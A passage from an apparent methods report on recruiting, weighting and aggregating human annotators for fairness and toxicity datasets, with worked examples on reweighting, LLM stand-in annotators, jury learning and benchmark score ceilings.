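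On posts about their own group, annotators from 16 of 29 groups labelled significantly differently from other annotators. Ten of these groups labelled more hate and six labelled less, though most differences were mild. Sharing the target's identity therefore doesn't reliably make people stricter, as Suvarna and colleagues also found for toxicity.

Giorgi and colleagues also compared every group of annotators on every kind of target and found significant differences in 900 of the 1,950 combinations. Atheists and young adults, for example, saw less hate than others did in posts about people with impaired hearing or sight. The total is probably too high, because the significance test assumes that labels are independent, but each annotator gave about 17. A few heavily labelled posts may dominate the results, because each label from the group is paired with each label from outside it. A post with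 100 labels, ten from the group, produces 900 pairs, whereas one with four labels, one from the group, produces only three.

Some of the most striking results involve transgender annotators, who made up at most 67 of the 7,950 people who gave their gender. These results are a good reason to recruit more transgender annotators for posts about gender and sexuality, but they are too uncertain to show how transgender people in general would answer.

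Random recruitment often leaves out the people an item is about. Muslims made up 38% of the religious targets in the corpus, more than any other group, but only 56 annotators (0.7%) were Muslim. If five annotators were drawn at random from that pool for each item, about 97% of items would have no Muslim annotator.

### A rule for choosing traits

A builder can narrow the list of traits in this order:

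1. Cover the groups that the items mention. For the comments about Muslims and Lutherans, that means religion. *Who and What?* similarly recommends that women of varied backgrounds label comments containing slurs against women.
2. Cover the people whom the decision affects, even if the items don't mention them. A dataset about automated welfare decisions needs claimants, and probably people on low incomes who might claim one day.
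3. Cover traits that have changed answers to a similar question. Evidence about fairness should count for more than evidence about toxicity, and effects that repeat in new annotators for more than effects found once.
4. Record a few other plausible traits without setting quotas for them, so that a later study can test whether they matter.

The usual choices of age, gender and race don't automatically pass this test. In Kumar and colleagues' data, women and men flagged toxic comments at nearly the same rate, and belonging to a racial minority raised the odds of flagging one by a factor of only 1.13. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who called religion very important as for those who called it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic comments as for those who hadn't. These figures are reasons to include religion and personal experience in a pilot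 study, but they don't prove that either changes fairness judgments.

For the Muslim and Lutheran pair, the relevant backgrounds under the rule are religion and education. Three religious groups (Muslims, Lutherans and everyone else) and two levels of education make six combinations instead of 243. Two annotators from each would give 12 labels per pair. As with DICES-350, a simple majority of such a pool wouldn't represent the public.

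The relevant traits can depend on the items being labelled. A builder whose dataset also has pairs about gender doesn't need Lutherans to label those pairs. For labels of skin tone, the annotators' own skin tone is probably more relevant than their religion.

A pilot can test the choice of backgrounds before the main survey. Zhang and Çöltekin recommend that all annotators label a shared set of items likely to cause disagreement. Otherwise one group may look stricter only because its members received worse comments.

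### The privacy cost of asking

Each extra question about background makes annotators easier to identify. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the categories for education, income, politics and religion alone make 8 × 5 × 8 × 9 = 2,880 combinations, with an average of fewer than three annotators per combination. Someone who knows an annotator's background might find that person's row in the data and learn their sexuality, or what they think of comments about Jews or gay people.

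Some demographic questions are dangerous to ask. Davani and colleagues note that collecting information about non-binary gender isn't safe in many countries, so they offered the option but set quotas only for men and women. Kumar and colleagues let participants decline every demographic question. Letting people decline protects them but leaves gaps in the data, which may be largest among those with the most to fear from answering.

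Annotators' identities are hardest to protect when the panel is small. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, used three annotators per country. The researchers made the background questions voluntary and published only combined answers for each country's team, because individual answers could have revealed who the annotators were. Eight of the nine annotators replied, and the researchers filled in the ninth person's background from their own knowledge. With summaries of this kind, readers can see which backgrounds a team included but cannot link any label to a background.

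With a larger pool, a builder can publish broad categories, such as "degree" and "no degree", next to each label and keep the detailed answers private. Categories that nobody plans to analyze are better left out of the questionnaire. The builder should tell annotators, before they answer the remaining questions, whether their answers will appear next to their labels.

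## Widening a narrow pool or correcting for it

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and 70% of group A and 40% of group B think it unfair to delete only one of the comments about Muslims and Lutherans. The share in the whole population is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. But if 90% of a dataset's annotators belong to group A, the share among annotators will average 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%, however large the pool is.

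Once a builder has decided which backgrounds the pool must cover, they can recruit more people from group B or give more weight to the B annotators already in the pool. Some researchers also propose using a language model to predict how the missing people would have answered.

### Recruiting the missing people

The usual method on crowdsourcing sites is a quota. To fill a pool of 100, the builder accepts only the first 50 suitable people from each group. This removes the 12-point error in the example if the B members who sign up think like the rest of group B.

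Quotas balance an annotator pool only on the traits they cover. POPQUORN's quotas covered sex, age and race, but not education. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) count 171 college-educated people and 85 others among those who rated offensiveness. Two-thirds of these raters were therefore college-educated, compared with fewer than half of American adults.

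Stratified sampling starts from a list of the population, such as a website's user accounts. The builder divides the list into groups and invites people from each at random. With 50 people from each group, the estimate in the example has a standard error of 4.7 points, only slightly lower than the 5.0 points from drawing 100 people at random from the whole list. The main advantage over a quota is that the builder also invites people who would never look for paid online tasks. Many of them won't reply, though, and builders of a fairness dataset meant to represent a whole country rarely have a suitable list.

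Volunteer sites attract a different mix of people. Brown and colleagues describe a set of toxicity labels from Lab in the Wild, a site where anyone can take part in studies. Of its 1,082 annotators, 766 were non-white and 296 were white, whereas white people made up three-quarters of POPQUORN's offensiveness pool. A dataset builder whose paid pool is mostly white might find more variety among volunteers, but can't control who takes part.

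Researchers can also invite people because they have a stake in the issue. Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) did this in *That is Unacceptable* for CADE, a dataset of 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities who faced public shaming. They recruited 57 annotators: 30 students of language technology, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers. Each person read a summary of the controversy, watched a news video about it and rated how acceptable the comments were. Afterwards the annotators criticized the process in a questionnaire, and some of the students and activists joined focus groups, opportunities that crowd workers seldom get.

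The resulting pool was narrow in other ways. Thirty-six of the 57 annotators belonged to Generation Z, and only three were older than millennials. Lo and colleagues recruited all 57 in Europe and acknowledge that the pool is unbalanced.

Unlike most datasets, CADE also includes a questionnaire on how much its annotators care about five moral concerns, such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Lo and colleagues used the answers to divide the annotators into a cluster of 41 people and a cluster of 16 who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. Both clusters gave an average unacceptability rating of 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but they differed over particular celebrities. For example, the smaller cluster was stricter about comments on Ellen DeGeneres and more lenient about those on the singer Lizzo.

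The moral scores had no significant correlation with gender, age or type of participant, so quotas for those traits might not have balanced the pool morally. With only 57 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Eleven of the 30 students fell into the smaller cluster but only two of the 17 activists did, a difference that could be due to chance. CADE's annotators judged what is acceptable to say, which is closer to fairness than toxicity is, but they did not judge equal treatment.

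| Method | How people enter the pool | Who may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | They apply before their group is full | People who never join online panels |
| Stratified sampling | The builder draws them at random from a list | People who aren't on the list or don't reply |
| Volunteer sites | They find the site and take an interest | People who never hear of it or don't care |
| Invitation by stake | Researchers approach them | Affected people with no link to the researchers or to an activist group |

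Even a pool with equal numbers from each group can be distorted by the absence of people who never join online panels. Suppose half of group B uses crowdsourcing sites, and 50% of those users would say "unfair" compared with 30% of non-users. Group B's true share is still 40%, but every B member in the pool comes from the half that uses these sites. A pool with equal numbers from A and B would therefore give 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%, when the true figure is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. The builder couldn't detect the remaining five-point error by checking the quotas, because they would all be full.

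### Reweighting the answers already collected

If recruiting more people is impossible, a builder can use post-stratification, which survey researchers have long used to correct unbalanced samples. Each annotator receives the weight

w = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

The weight is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for group A and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for group B. Among 100 annotators, the 90 from group A then count as 50 people, and so do the ten from group B. The weighted share who say "unfair" is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, the correct answer.

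The price is precision, because half of the result now depends on ten people. If one of them changes their mind, the estimate moves by five points. A standard formula, which *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

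The effective sample size for this pool is (90 × 0.556 + 10 × 5)² / (90 × 0.556² + 10 × 5²) = 100² / 277.8 = 36, so the 100 annotators provide roughly as much information as 36 equally weighted annotators.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many people judge the item. The next table gives the typical error of the estimated share when exactly 90% of the annotators belong to group A. This error combines the pool's bias with random error.

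| Annotators judging the item | Effective sample size | Error without weights | Error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 19 points | 26 points |
| 100 | 36 | 13 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 360 | 12 points | 3 points |

In this example, weighting makes the estimate for a single item worse if fewer than about 31 people judge it. Most fairness datasets have far fewer annotators per item. Weighting is more useful for averages over many items, where more members of group B contribute.

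Any additional annotators should come from the smaller group. Adding 20 people from group B to the pool of 100 and recalculating the weights reduces the typical error from 8.1 points to 5.1, whereas adding 20 people from group A leaves it at about 8.0.

Weighting assumes that people in the sample answer the same way, on average, as people in the population with the same recorded traits. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) states this assumption formally. Here, it requires the ten B annotators to resemble the B members who are absent. If all ten come from the half of group B that uses crowdsourcing sites, the weighted estimate is 60%, the same as with quotas. That is better than the unweighted 68%, but a larger pool of the same kind would not bring it closer to 55%.

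The chosen traits also have to be related to the answers. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions* describes a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the error. Presumably, people who answered the poll voted differently from people of the same region, sex and age who didn't. Likewise, if opinions about the two comments depend on religion, weighting by age will do little to reduce the error.

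Weighting cannot restore a group with no members in the pool, because the formula would divide by the group's share of the pool, which is zero. A pool may also contain Muslims and people over 65 but no Muslims over 65. Raking avoids this division by zero by adjusting the weights to match the total for each trait in turn until all the totals are right. A multilevel model can instead predict what older Muslims would say from the answers of younger Muslims and other older people. Both methods rely on assumptions about the missing group, and neither can reveal a view that only older Muslims hold.

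### How PAIR reweights training data

A label's weight can also affect what a model learns. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, turn weights into copies of labels, so that any ordinary training program can use them. (Lerner and colleagues' ensemble, which gave each group's model one vote, pursued a similar aim by other means.) The algorithm has four steps:

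1. Divide the annotators into groups and calculate each group's weight as above.
2. Multiply all the weights by the same constant, chosen so that rounding will not distort them.
3. Round each weight to a whole number and subtract one, which gives the number of extra copies.
4. Add that many copies of each label to the training data.

In the running example, multiplying 0.56 and 5 by 1.8 gives 1 and 9. The builder keeps one copy of each A label and adds eight copies of each B label, which makes 90 labels from each group. Without the multiplication, the weights would round to 1 and 5, the data would contain 90 A labels and 50 B labels, and the share of "unfair" labels would be 59% instead of 55%. Copying labels adds no new opinions, because the 90 B labels still come from ten people.

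Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets, using real labels for offensive language and hate speech to set how likely people were to label each tweet as offensive or hateful. They then invented two equally common types of annotator, one less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and the other more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

| Version of the dataset | Labels per tweet from the lenient type | From the strict type |
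|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, plus 3 copies |

They trained the language model RoBERTa on each version and measured the gap between its average predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the average share of people who called the tweets offensive. With the unbalanced data, this gap grew as the two types differed more, but with the adjusted data it stayed about as small as with the representative data. The models' F1 scores hardly differed, so a builder who checked only whether the yes-or-no answers were right would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

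PAIR gave no clear benefit for hate speech. Eckman and colleagues suggest that positive labels were too rare, since annotators applied the hate-speech label only about 17% of the time. Results were better on the tweets that divided annotators most evenly, where their backgrounds probably matter most.

A small error in the average can also hide large errors on individual tweets. If 20% of people call one tweet offensive and 80% call another offensive, a model that predicts 80% for the first and 20% for the second has the right average but is wrong by 60 points on each. Eckman and colleagues first described their measure as tweet-by-tweet error, but a reader found that it was the difference between averages. The corrected paper includes both. Like the F1 scores, the tweet-by-tweet error showed no strong differences between the four versions. PAIR therefore seems to correct how often a model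 labels tweets offensive overall, without clearly improving its predictions for individual tweets.

The corrected version has no results for real groups of annotators. In the simulation, the three strict annotators who remained were always typical of their type, so the assumption behind weighting was true by design. A test on real data would need a large, well-balanced pool. Researchers could then remove most of one group and check whether PAIR recovers the original result. That test would still leave out people who never joined the pool.

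### Letting a language model stand in

Language models are a tempting substitute for people who are hard to recruit, because they are cheap, immediately available and can be prompted to answer as anyone. A dataset builder can tell a model to answer as a member of group B (demographic prompting) or ask it to estimate what percentage of group B would call the deletion unfair.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for asking about percentages. Models and separate human participants estimated what share of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. The study compared these estimates with toxicity ratings of each comment by at least 50 American crowd workers from that group. A single GPT model had a lower average error than a single person, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's judgments, one model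 estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a few people's answers give a poor estimate of a percentage. On the item in the running example, the average of four B annotators is typically wrong by 24 points, so a model could be wrong by that much and still match their accuracy. Asking four more B annotators would reduce the error to 17 points. But Amin and colleagues found that asking the same model again helped little, because it gave nearly the same answer.

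In tests on DICES-350, the models' errors also increased as groups became more specific and were generally larger for smaller racial groups, which are the groups a builder is most likely to need a model for. Human guessers were better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Amin and colleagues warn against extending their findings to moral judgments without further tests, and accept that some decisions need the affected people's participation however accurate a model is.

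### Whose answers models give

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared POPQUORN's human ratings of offensiveness and politeness with ratings from GPT-4o and Claude, which were given no instructions about identity. The regression gave each annotator a separate baseline. On the five-point scale, both models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators', by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. For offensiveness, the models' ratings were also further from those of older annotators. There was no significant difference between women and men.

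Schäfer and colleagues stress that these effects are small and that demographics explain little of the distance between people and models. Some of the larger effects are based on few people. For example, the models' politeness ratings were up to 0.57 points further from those of people who had not finished high school than from those of other educational groups, but the people who had not finished gave only 76 of the 11,151 labels.

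The researchers also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a star sign or a house number. These changed the ratings, sometimes more than demographic details did, but without a consistent pattern. So a builder who adds "you are a Muslim woman" to a prompt and gets a different label can't assume the change reflects what Muslim women think.

Brown and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. They collected 75,223 labels from three models on four tasks about toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, and measured how often these matched individual annotators' labels. The models tended to agree more with white annotators on POPQUORN's two tasks, but more with non-white annotators on the Lab in the Wild data. The gaps were at most about five percentage points, and how much annotators disagreed about a text mattered far more than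 their demographics.

That conclusion may be too strong, because they combined all non-white annotators into one group. Schäfer and colleagues found that the models were significantly further from Black annotators but not from Asian ones, and merging the two would hide part of the difference. But both studies found the lean toward white annotators in POPQUORN, where only 65 of the 262 people who rated offensiveness were non-white. The Lab in the Wild result is a reason to doubt that every dataset would show the same lean.

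The largest of these comparisons, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026), tested 23 models with downloadable weights on offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets. It compared the whole spread of ratings, not just the average. For one comment, four men gave ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups average 2.5. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and falls by 0.25 for every step that answers would have to move, on average, to turn one group's spread into the other's. Here that average is one step, so the score is 0.75.

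Without a demographic profile, the models matched white and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile moved base models, which have learned only to continue text, closer to every group they were told to represent. It moved instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and are the kind most people use, closer to some groups and away from others.

| Profile given to instruction-tuned models | Effect on similarity to that group |
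|---|---|
| White, man, college degree or high school | Closer |
| Asian, woman or graduate degree | Further away |
| Black, all three tasks | Further away, by 0.033 |
| Black, offensiveness only | Further away, by 0.074 |
| Black woman, offensiveness only | Further away, by 0.087 |

The models seem to have exaggerated or invented differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated emails as less polite than average, but an Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite. Larger models were more accurate overall but did not respond better to profiles.

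The human ratings in this comparison are also uncertain, because each text had only about six and two of the three tasks again came from POPQUORN. The 0.052 difference is about 0.2 points on the original five-point scale. *Who and What?* found a gap of the same size between Black and Asian annotators, but it was no longer significant once the paper allowed for individual strictness. If Black annotators' true average is no higher than other people's, the models exaggerated even more than the figures suggest.

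Simulated people may also be too alike. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave two models the profiles of real European survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The profiles predicted about 70% of the variation in the models' answers but only 19% in the respondents'. A thousand simulated members of group B would therefore probably disagree with each other much less than a thousand real ones, and adding them to a pool would make its labels look more certain than they are.

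### Checking a model against a few real answers

A model's mistakes matter less if a builder can measure and subtract them. Suppose a model estimates that group B would answer "unfair" for 60% of the labels in a large dataset. The builder asks members of group B to label a random sample. The model predicts 62% for that sample, but they answer "unfair" 43% of the time, so the model is 19 points too high. Subtracting 19 points from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 41%.

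In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) applied this kind of correction to each age group separately, using 1,000 POPQUORN labels per task and 200 human answers to check GPT-5.2. For offensiveness, the model's own estimates for people aged 50 and over were wrong by 25 to 28 percentage points, with the largest error when it received a demographic profile. The correction reduced the error to 5.6 points. For politeness, the model was nearly as accurate on average without the correction as with it.

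They also tried spending more of the 200 human labels on groups that the model predicted badly. For offensiveness, this reduced the error for the over-50s slightly further, to 5.2 points, but raised the average error across age groups from 3.9 to 6.0. In simulations with a 90% majority and a 10% minority, the approach helped mainly when the model was much worse at predicting the minority and people supplied at least a fifth of the labels.

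Their main comparison doesn't include an estimate from the 200 human answers alone, so it is unclear how much the model contributed. The correction also applies to a group's average over the whole dataset, so a builder can't use it to predict whether group B would call the deletion of a particular comment unfair.

In the running example, the average of the ten B annotators is typically wrong by about 15 points on a single item, so a model that came within 10 points of group B's true share would improve the estimate. To find out whether a model is that accurate, a builder needs many B members to judge at least a sample of similar items. A builder who can't recruit any B members should publish the labels as group A's judgment and keep any machine-made labels in a separate column.

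## Combining disagreeing labels and scoring a model

The builder of a dataset has to decide how to handle items on which the annotators disagreed. If six of ten people call it unfair to delete only one of the comments about Muslims and Lutherans, the dataset can record "unfair", "60% unfair" or all ten answers. Some builders ask the annotators to discuss the item until they agree, let an expert decide, or drop either the item or the people who disagreed.

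| Method | What it assumes | What it discards | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common answer is correct, or is all the dataset needs to record | How many people disagreed, and who | The pool represents the target population and only the majority view matters |
| Discussion to consensus | People disagree because they missed something | First opinions, and the views of people who give way | The instructions settle the answer |
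| Expert adjudication | The expert knows more or has the final say | The annotators' view wherever the expert overrules it | The label follows a legal or technical standard |
| Dropping outlying annotators | People who often disagree are careless | Consistent minority views | Separate evidence shows carelessness |
| Dropping contested items | Contested items are faulty | The cases on which people hold different views | The item itself makes no sense |
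| Averaging | The points on the scale are evenly spaced | Whether people chose the middle or the two extremes | Ratings cluster around one point |
| Keeping the distribution | There are enough annotators to estimate each share | Who gave which answer | The aim is to measure how divided people are |
| Releasing disaggregated labels | Users will choose a method and say which | Nothing | The builder can protect annotators' identities |

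### What the methods lose

A majority vote can create contradictions that no annotator expressed. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which two sentences contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second group don't, the sentences get opposite labels, even though every annotator may have been consistent. A model is then trained on these contradictory labels.

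Discussion among annotators can hide disagreement completely, because the only Muslim in a group of five may give way to the other four. Dataset builders who use discussion should save and publish the answers each annotator gave before it.

With expert adjudication, the label depends on which expert the dataset builder picks. Davani and colleagues cite research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. Experts also disagree among themselves. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of a Reddit forum whose moderators disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts. If only one moderator had labelled each post, the dataset would have shown no disagreement.

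Dropping contested items can remove most of a dataset. In the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, annotators disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments, so keeping only the comments they fully agreed on would leave 15%. Gordon and colleagues object that the model will still have to classify contested comments when a site uses it.

Dropping items that make no sense is easier to justify. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote scenarios in which someone asks for advice and has two options. Three people checked whether each scenario posed a real choice, and the researchers dropped the 8% of scenarios that at least one checker rejected. The checkers didn't say which option was better, so the rule did not favor scenarios with an obvious answer.

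Keeping the distribution of labels shows disagreement that an average would hide. A site still has to delete the comment or leave it up, and knowing that 40% of people would object doesn't settle which it should do.

### How quality filters remove minority views

Many dataset builders remove annotators who often disagree with the majority because they assume those annotators weren't paying attention. Suppose a pool of 100 people has 80 who agree with the majority on 80% of items on average, 15 careful dissenters who agree with it on 60%, and five who click at random and match it half the time. Each person labels 20 items, and the builder removes anyone who matches the majority on fewer than 12.

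| Type of annotator | In the pool | Chance of removal | Expected number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually agrees with the majority | 80 | 1% | 1 |
| Careful dissenter | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| Clicks at random | 5 | 75% | 4 |

The filter removes more careful annotators who disagree with the others than careless ones. It also raises the agreement coefficient, which makes the dataset look better. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study by Kapania and co-workers in which people who build machine-learning systems could not tell minority opinions from noise.

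Other checks don't depend on agreement with the majority. Fleisig and colleagues recommend control items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested their three checkers in a similar way. Each scenario was supposed to match a statement about how to behave, and the researchers shuffled the statements for 100 scenarios so that they should no longer fit. The checkers rejected 87% of the shuffled pairs, compared with the usual 8%. The researchers found that the remaining 13% of shuffled pairs happened to make sense.

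A builder can also show people the same item twice. Gordon and colleagues analysed about 100,000 repeated labels in a large toxicity dataset from Jigsaw, a Google company. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people changed their own answer 29% of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement between annotators therefore comes from individuals answering inconsistently. A careful annotator who disagrees with the majority should usually give the same answer twice, but so will someone who clicks "unfair" every time, so a builder needs other checks too.

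### Predicting each annotator separately

To preserve individual views, Davani and colleagues built models that predict each annotator's label and combine the predictions only at the end. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. Their best model processes each post once, predicts a label for each of the 18 annotators, and takes the majority as its final answer.

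This model predicted the annotators' majority label with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority votes. Eighteen separate models scored 53.5, probably because each learned from just one annotator's labels. The spread of the 18 predictions also tracked human disagreement better than standard measures of model confidence, so a site could use it to decide which posts to send to a human reviewer.

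The advantage was less clear on an emotion dataset with 82 annotators. The new method scored higher than the model trained on majority votes for only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had given fewer than 1,000 training labels each, and most emotions were rare, so the model had little data on how some people labelled. With only the 53 most active annotators, the new method scored higher on four emotions, but the two methods' ranges of scores largely overlapped.

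These comparisons still used the majority vote as the correct answer. Fleisig and colleagues point out that most research on modelling disagreement does the same, which makes it hard to show the benefit of preserving minority views.

### Choosing a jury

Predicting individuals makes it possible to choose whose predictions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that lets a site's moderators fill the 12 seats of an imaginary jury, for instance with six women and six men, or with more Black jurors when a comment is about race. It then works in four steps:

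1. Pick real annotators from the dataset who fit the seats.
2. Predict how each of them would rate the new comment.
3. Average the 12 predicted ratings.
4. Repeat with other annotators who fit the seats, and report the median of the averages.

The researchers trained the system on Kumar and colleagues' data, in which toxicity ratings run from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that makes the same prediction for every annotator. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning how individuals rate. That fits the later finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that demographic traits add little.

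Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries, and the researchers could analyze 16 of them. The juries gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset, and non-binary people 31.5 times. Using these juries changed 14% of the system's decisions, though this doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

The system predicts each juror's vote on a new comment from that person's earlier labels rather than asking them. Most of these people labelled about 20 comments each. The dataset also can't have had many non-binary annotators. Their representation rose 31.5-fold, and a jury can't be more than 100% non-binary, so their original share was at most about 3%. Predictions for the same few people must therefore fill many of the non-binary seats.

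The system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. This is useful even to a builder who doesn't want juries, because it identifies fragile decisions, such as those that replacing one juror would reverse.

### What followed

Later research tested whether such predictions work for new cases and for people with unusual views. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 users of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. That question is closer to fairness than a question about toxicity is.

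Their best model predicted individual verdicts with 86% accuracy, even for users whose verdicts it had not trained on, because it could use those users' other comments. But it had usually trained on other people's verdicts on the same conflict. On entirely new conflicts, the models were only 67% to 70% accurate. About 71% of all verdicts favored the person asking, so a program that always sided with that person would have scored roughly the same or slightly better. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a fairness model, because it has to judge new cases.

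More recent studies still report problems with sparse data. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), on moral judgments of texts, notes that an earlier attempt to train a separate classifier for each annotator gave very variable predictions because each had supplied so few labels. As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and predicts each group's answer. This was more accurate than either a majority vote or one model per annotator, and required less computing. But an annotator who agrees with no group would presumably still be put in one.

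*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, with 15 prediction methods run on 46 English datasets. The methods were worse at predicting annotators who often disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of its maximum possible value. The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference.

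The first result suggests that modelling individuals may not protect minority views. Carelessness may explain part of this result, though, because careless annotators also disagree often and no method can predict random clicks. The result on the number of labels is less certain than it looks, because the analysis gave more weight to annotators with more test labels, so those who had labelled very little barely influenced it.

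Lowmanstone and colleagues advise builders who want accurate predictions to write guidelines that increase agreement among annotators. In a fairness dataset, such guidelines could replace the annotators' views with the builder's.

### The highest score a single answer can get

Suppose every item in a benchmark splits people 70 to 30. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100% against the gold labels, but it agrees with only 70% of individual judgments, and no model that gives one answer per item can do better. In general, if sᵢ is the share of people who give the most common answer to item i, the ceiling is the average of these shares:

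highest possible agreement with individuals = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

A benchmark with equal numbers of 90–10 and 60–40 items, for example, has a ceiling of 75%. The next table shows how three models would do on the 70–30 benchmark. The last column shows the gap between the share of people who favor the majority view and the share of the model's answers that do.

| Model | Match with majority label | Agreement with individuals | Distance from the human split |
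|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
| Gives each answer as often as people do | 70% | 58% | 0 points |
| Always gives the minority answer | 0% | 30% | 70 points |

The model that reproduces human opinion perfectly scores worse than the first model on two of the three measures. Its 58% score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3. Training a model to score well against majority labels therefore makes it less likely to reflect how divided people are.

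Small panels lead to overestimates of the highest score a model can reach. If 70% of people would give an item one label and 30% the other, three annotators will be unanimous 37% of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the majority share will average 79% instead of the true 70%. With ten annotators, it will average 71%.

Gordon and colleagues' 2021 study measured how far scores fall on real data. For toxicity, the researchers used ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. They first used the rate at which people contradicted themselves to try to separate settled opinions from slips. For a comment with six votes for "toxic" and four against, their formula gives a split of about 65 to 35. They then scored an imaginary program that always gives the majority answer and would get a perfect score by the usual method.

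| Task | Usual score | Score when every annotator's settled opinion counts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments (ROC AUC) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 100% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on websites (accuracy) | 100% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs (accuracy) | 100% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of ambiguous words (accuracy) | 100% | 99.7% |

A real toxicity model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73, almost exactly the score of the imaginary program. Most of this apparent loss came from disagreement between people, so predicting the majority label better would hardly have raised the score. A model could still exceed 0.73 on this measure if it ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic.

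The correction for slips is also rough. When the researchers checked it against annotators who had labelled the same comment at least three times, it closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy. But without the correction, the toxicity score would have been even lower, at 0.70. None of the five tasks concerned fairness, so a fairness benchmark needs its own estimate.

### When another pool would reverse the labels

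The ceiling reflects disagreement within one pool. A different pool might also choose different gold labels. Suppose a model matches 80 of 100 gold labels on a yes-or-no question, and another pool would reverse 12 of those labels. The model's score against the new labels could range from 68, if it had matched all 12, to 92, if it had missed them all.

If the reversals are unrelated to the model's errors, about 9.6 of the 12 will be items it had matched and 2.4 items it had missed. The expected score is then 80 − 9.6 + 2.4 = 72.8. But reversals probably fall on contested items, and if the model does little better than chance on those, the score hardly changes.

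Reversing labels can change the gap between two models by twice as much as it changes either model's score. Suppose model A scores 80 and model B scores 76, and A matched the original labels on all 12 reversed items while B missed them all. A then drops to 68 and B rises to 88, so A's 4-point lead becomes a 20-point deficit.

Twelve reversals in 100 is a modest assumption. In Jha's study, two unanimous pairs of annotators chose opposite winners on 9.2% of items, and the safety experts who relabelled DICES-350 disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34%. With 34 reversals, a model that scored 80 could instead score anywhere from 46 to 86.

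### Two evaluations from 2026

*Fair Like Us?* shows how much the choice of score matters. Models and people imagined being one of four pirates who had found ten items of buried treasure. After somebody else divided the treasure, they either said whether their share was acceptable or decided whether to swap it for another pirate's. The human data consists of 1,500 answers from 150 people to 372 different questions, or about four answers per question.

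| Model | Agreement with individual answers | Agreement with the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 67.4% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 60.9% | 68.3% |
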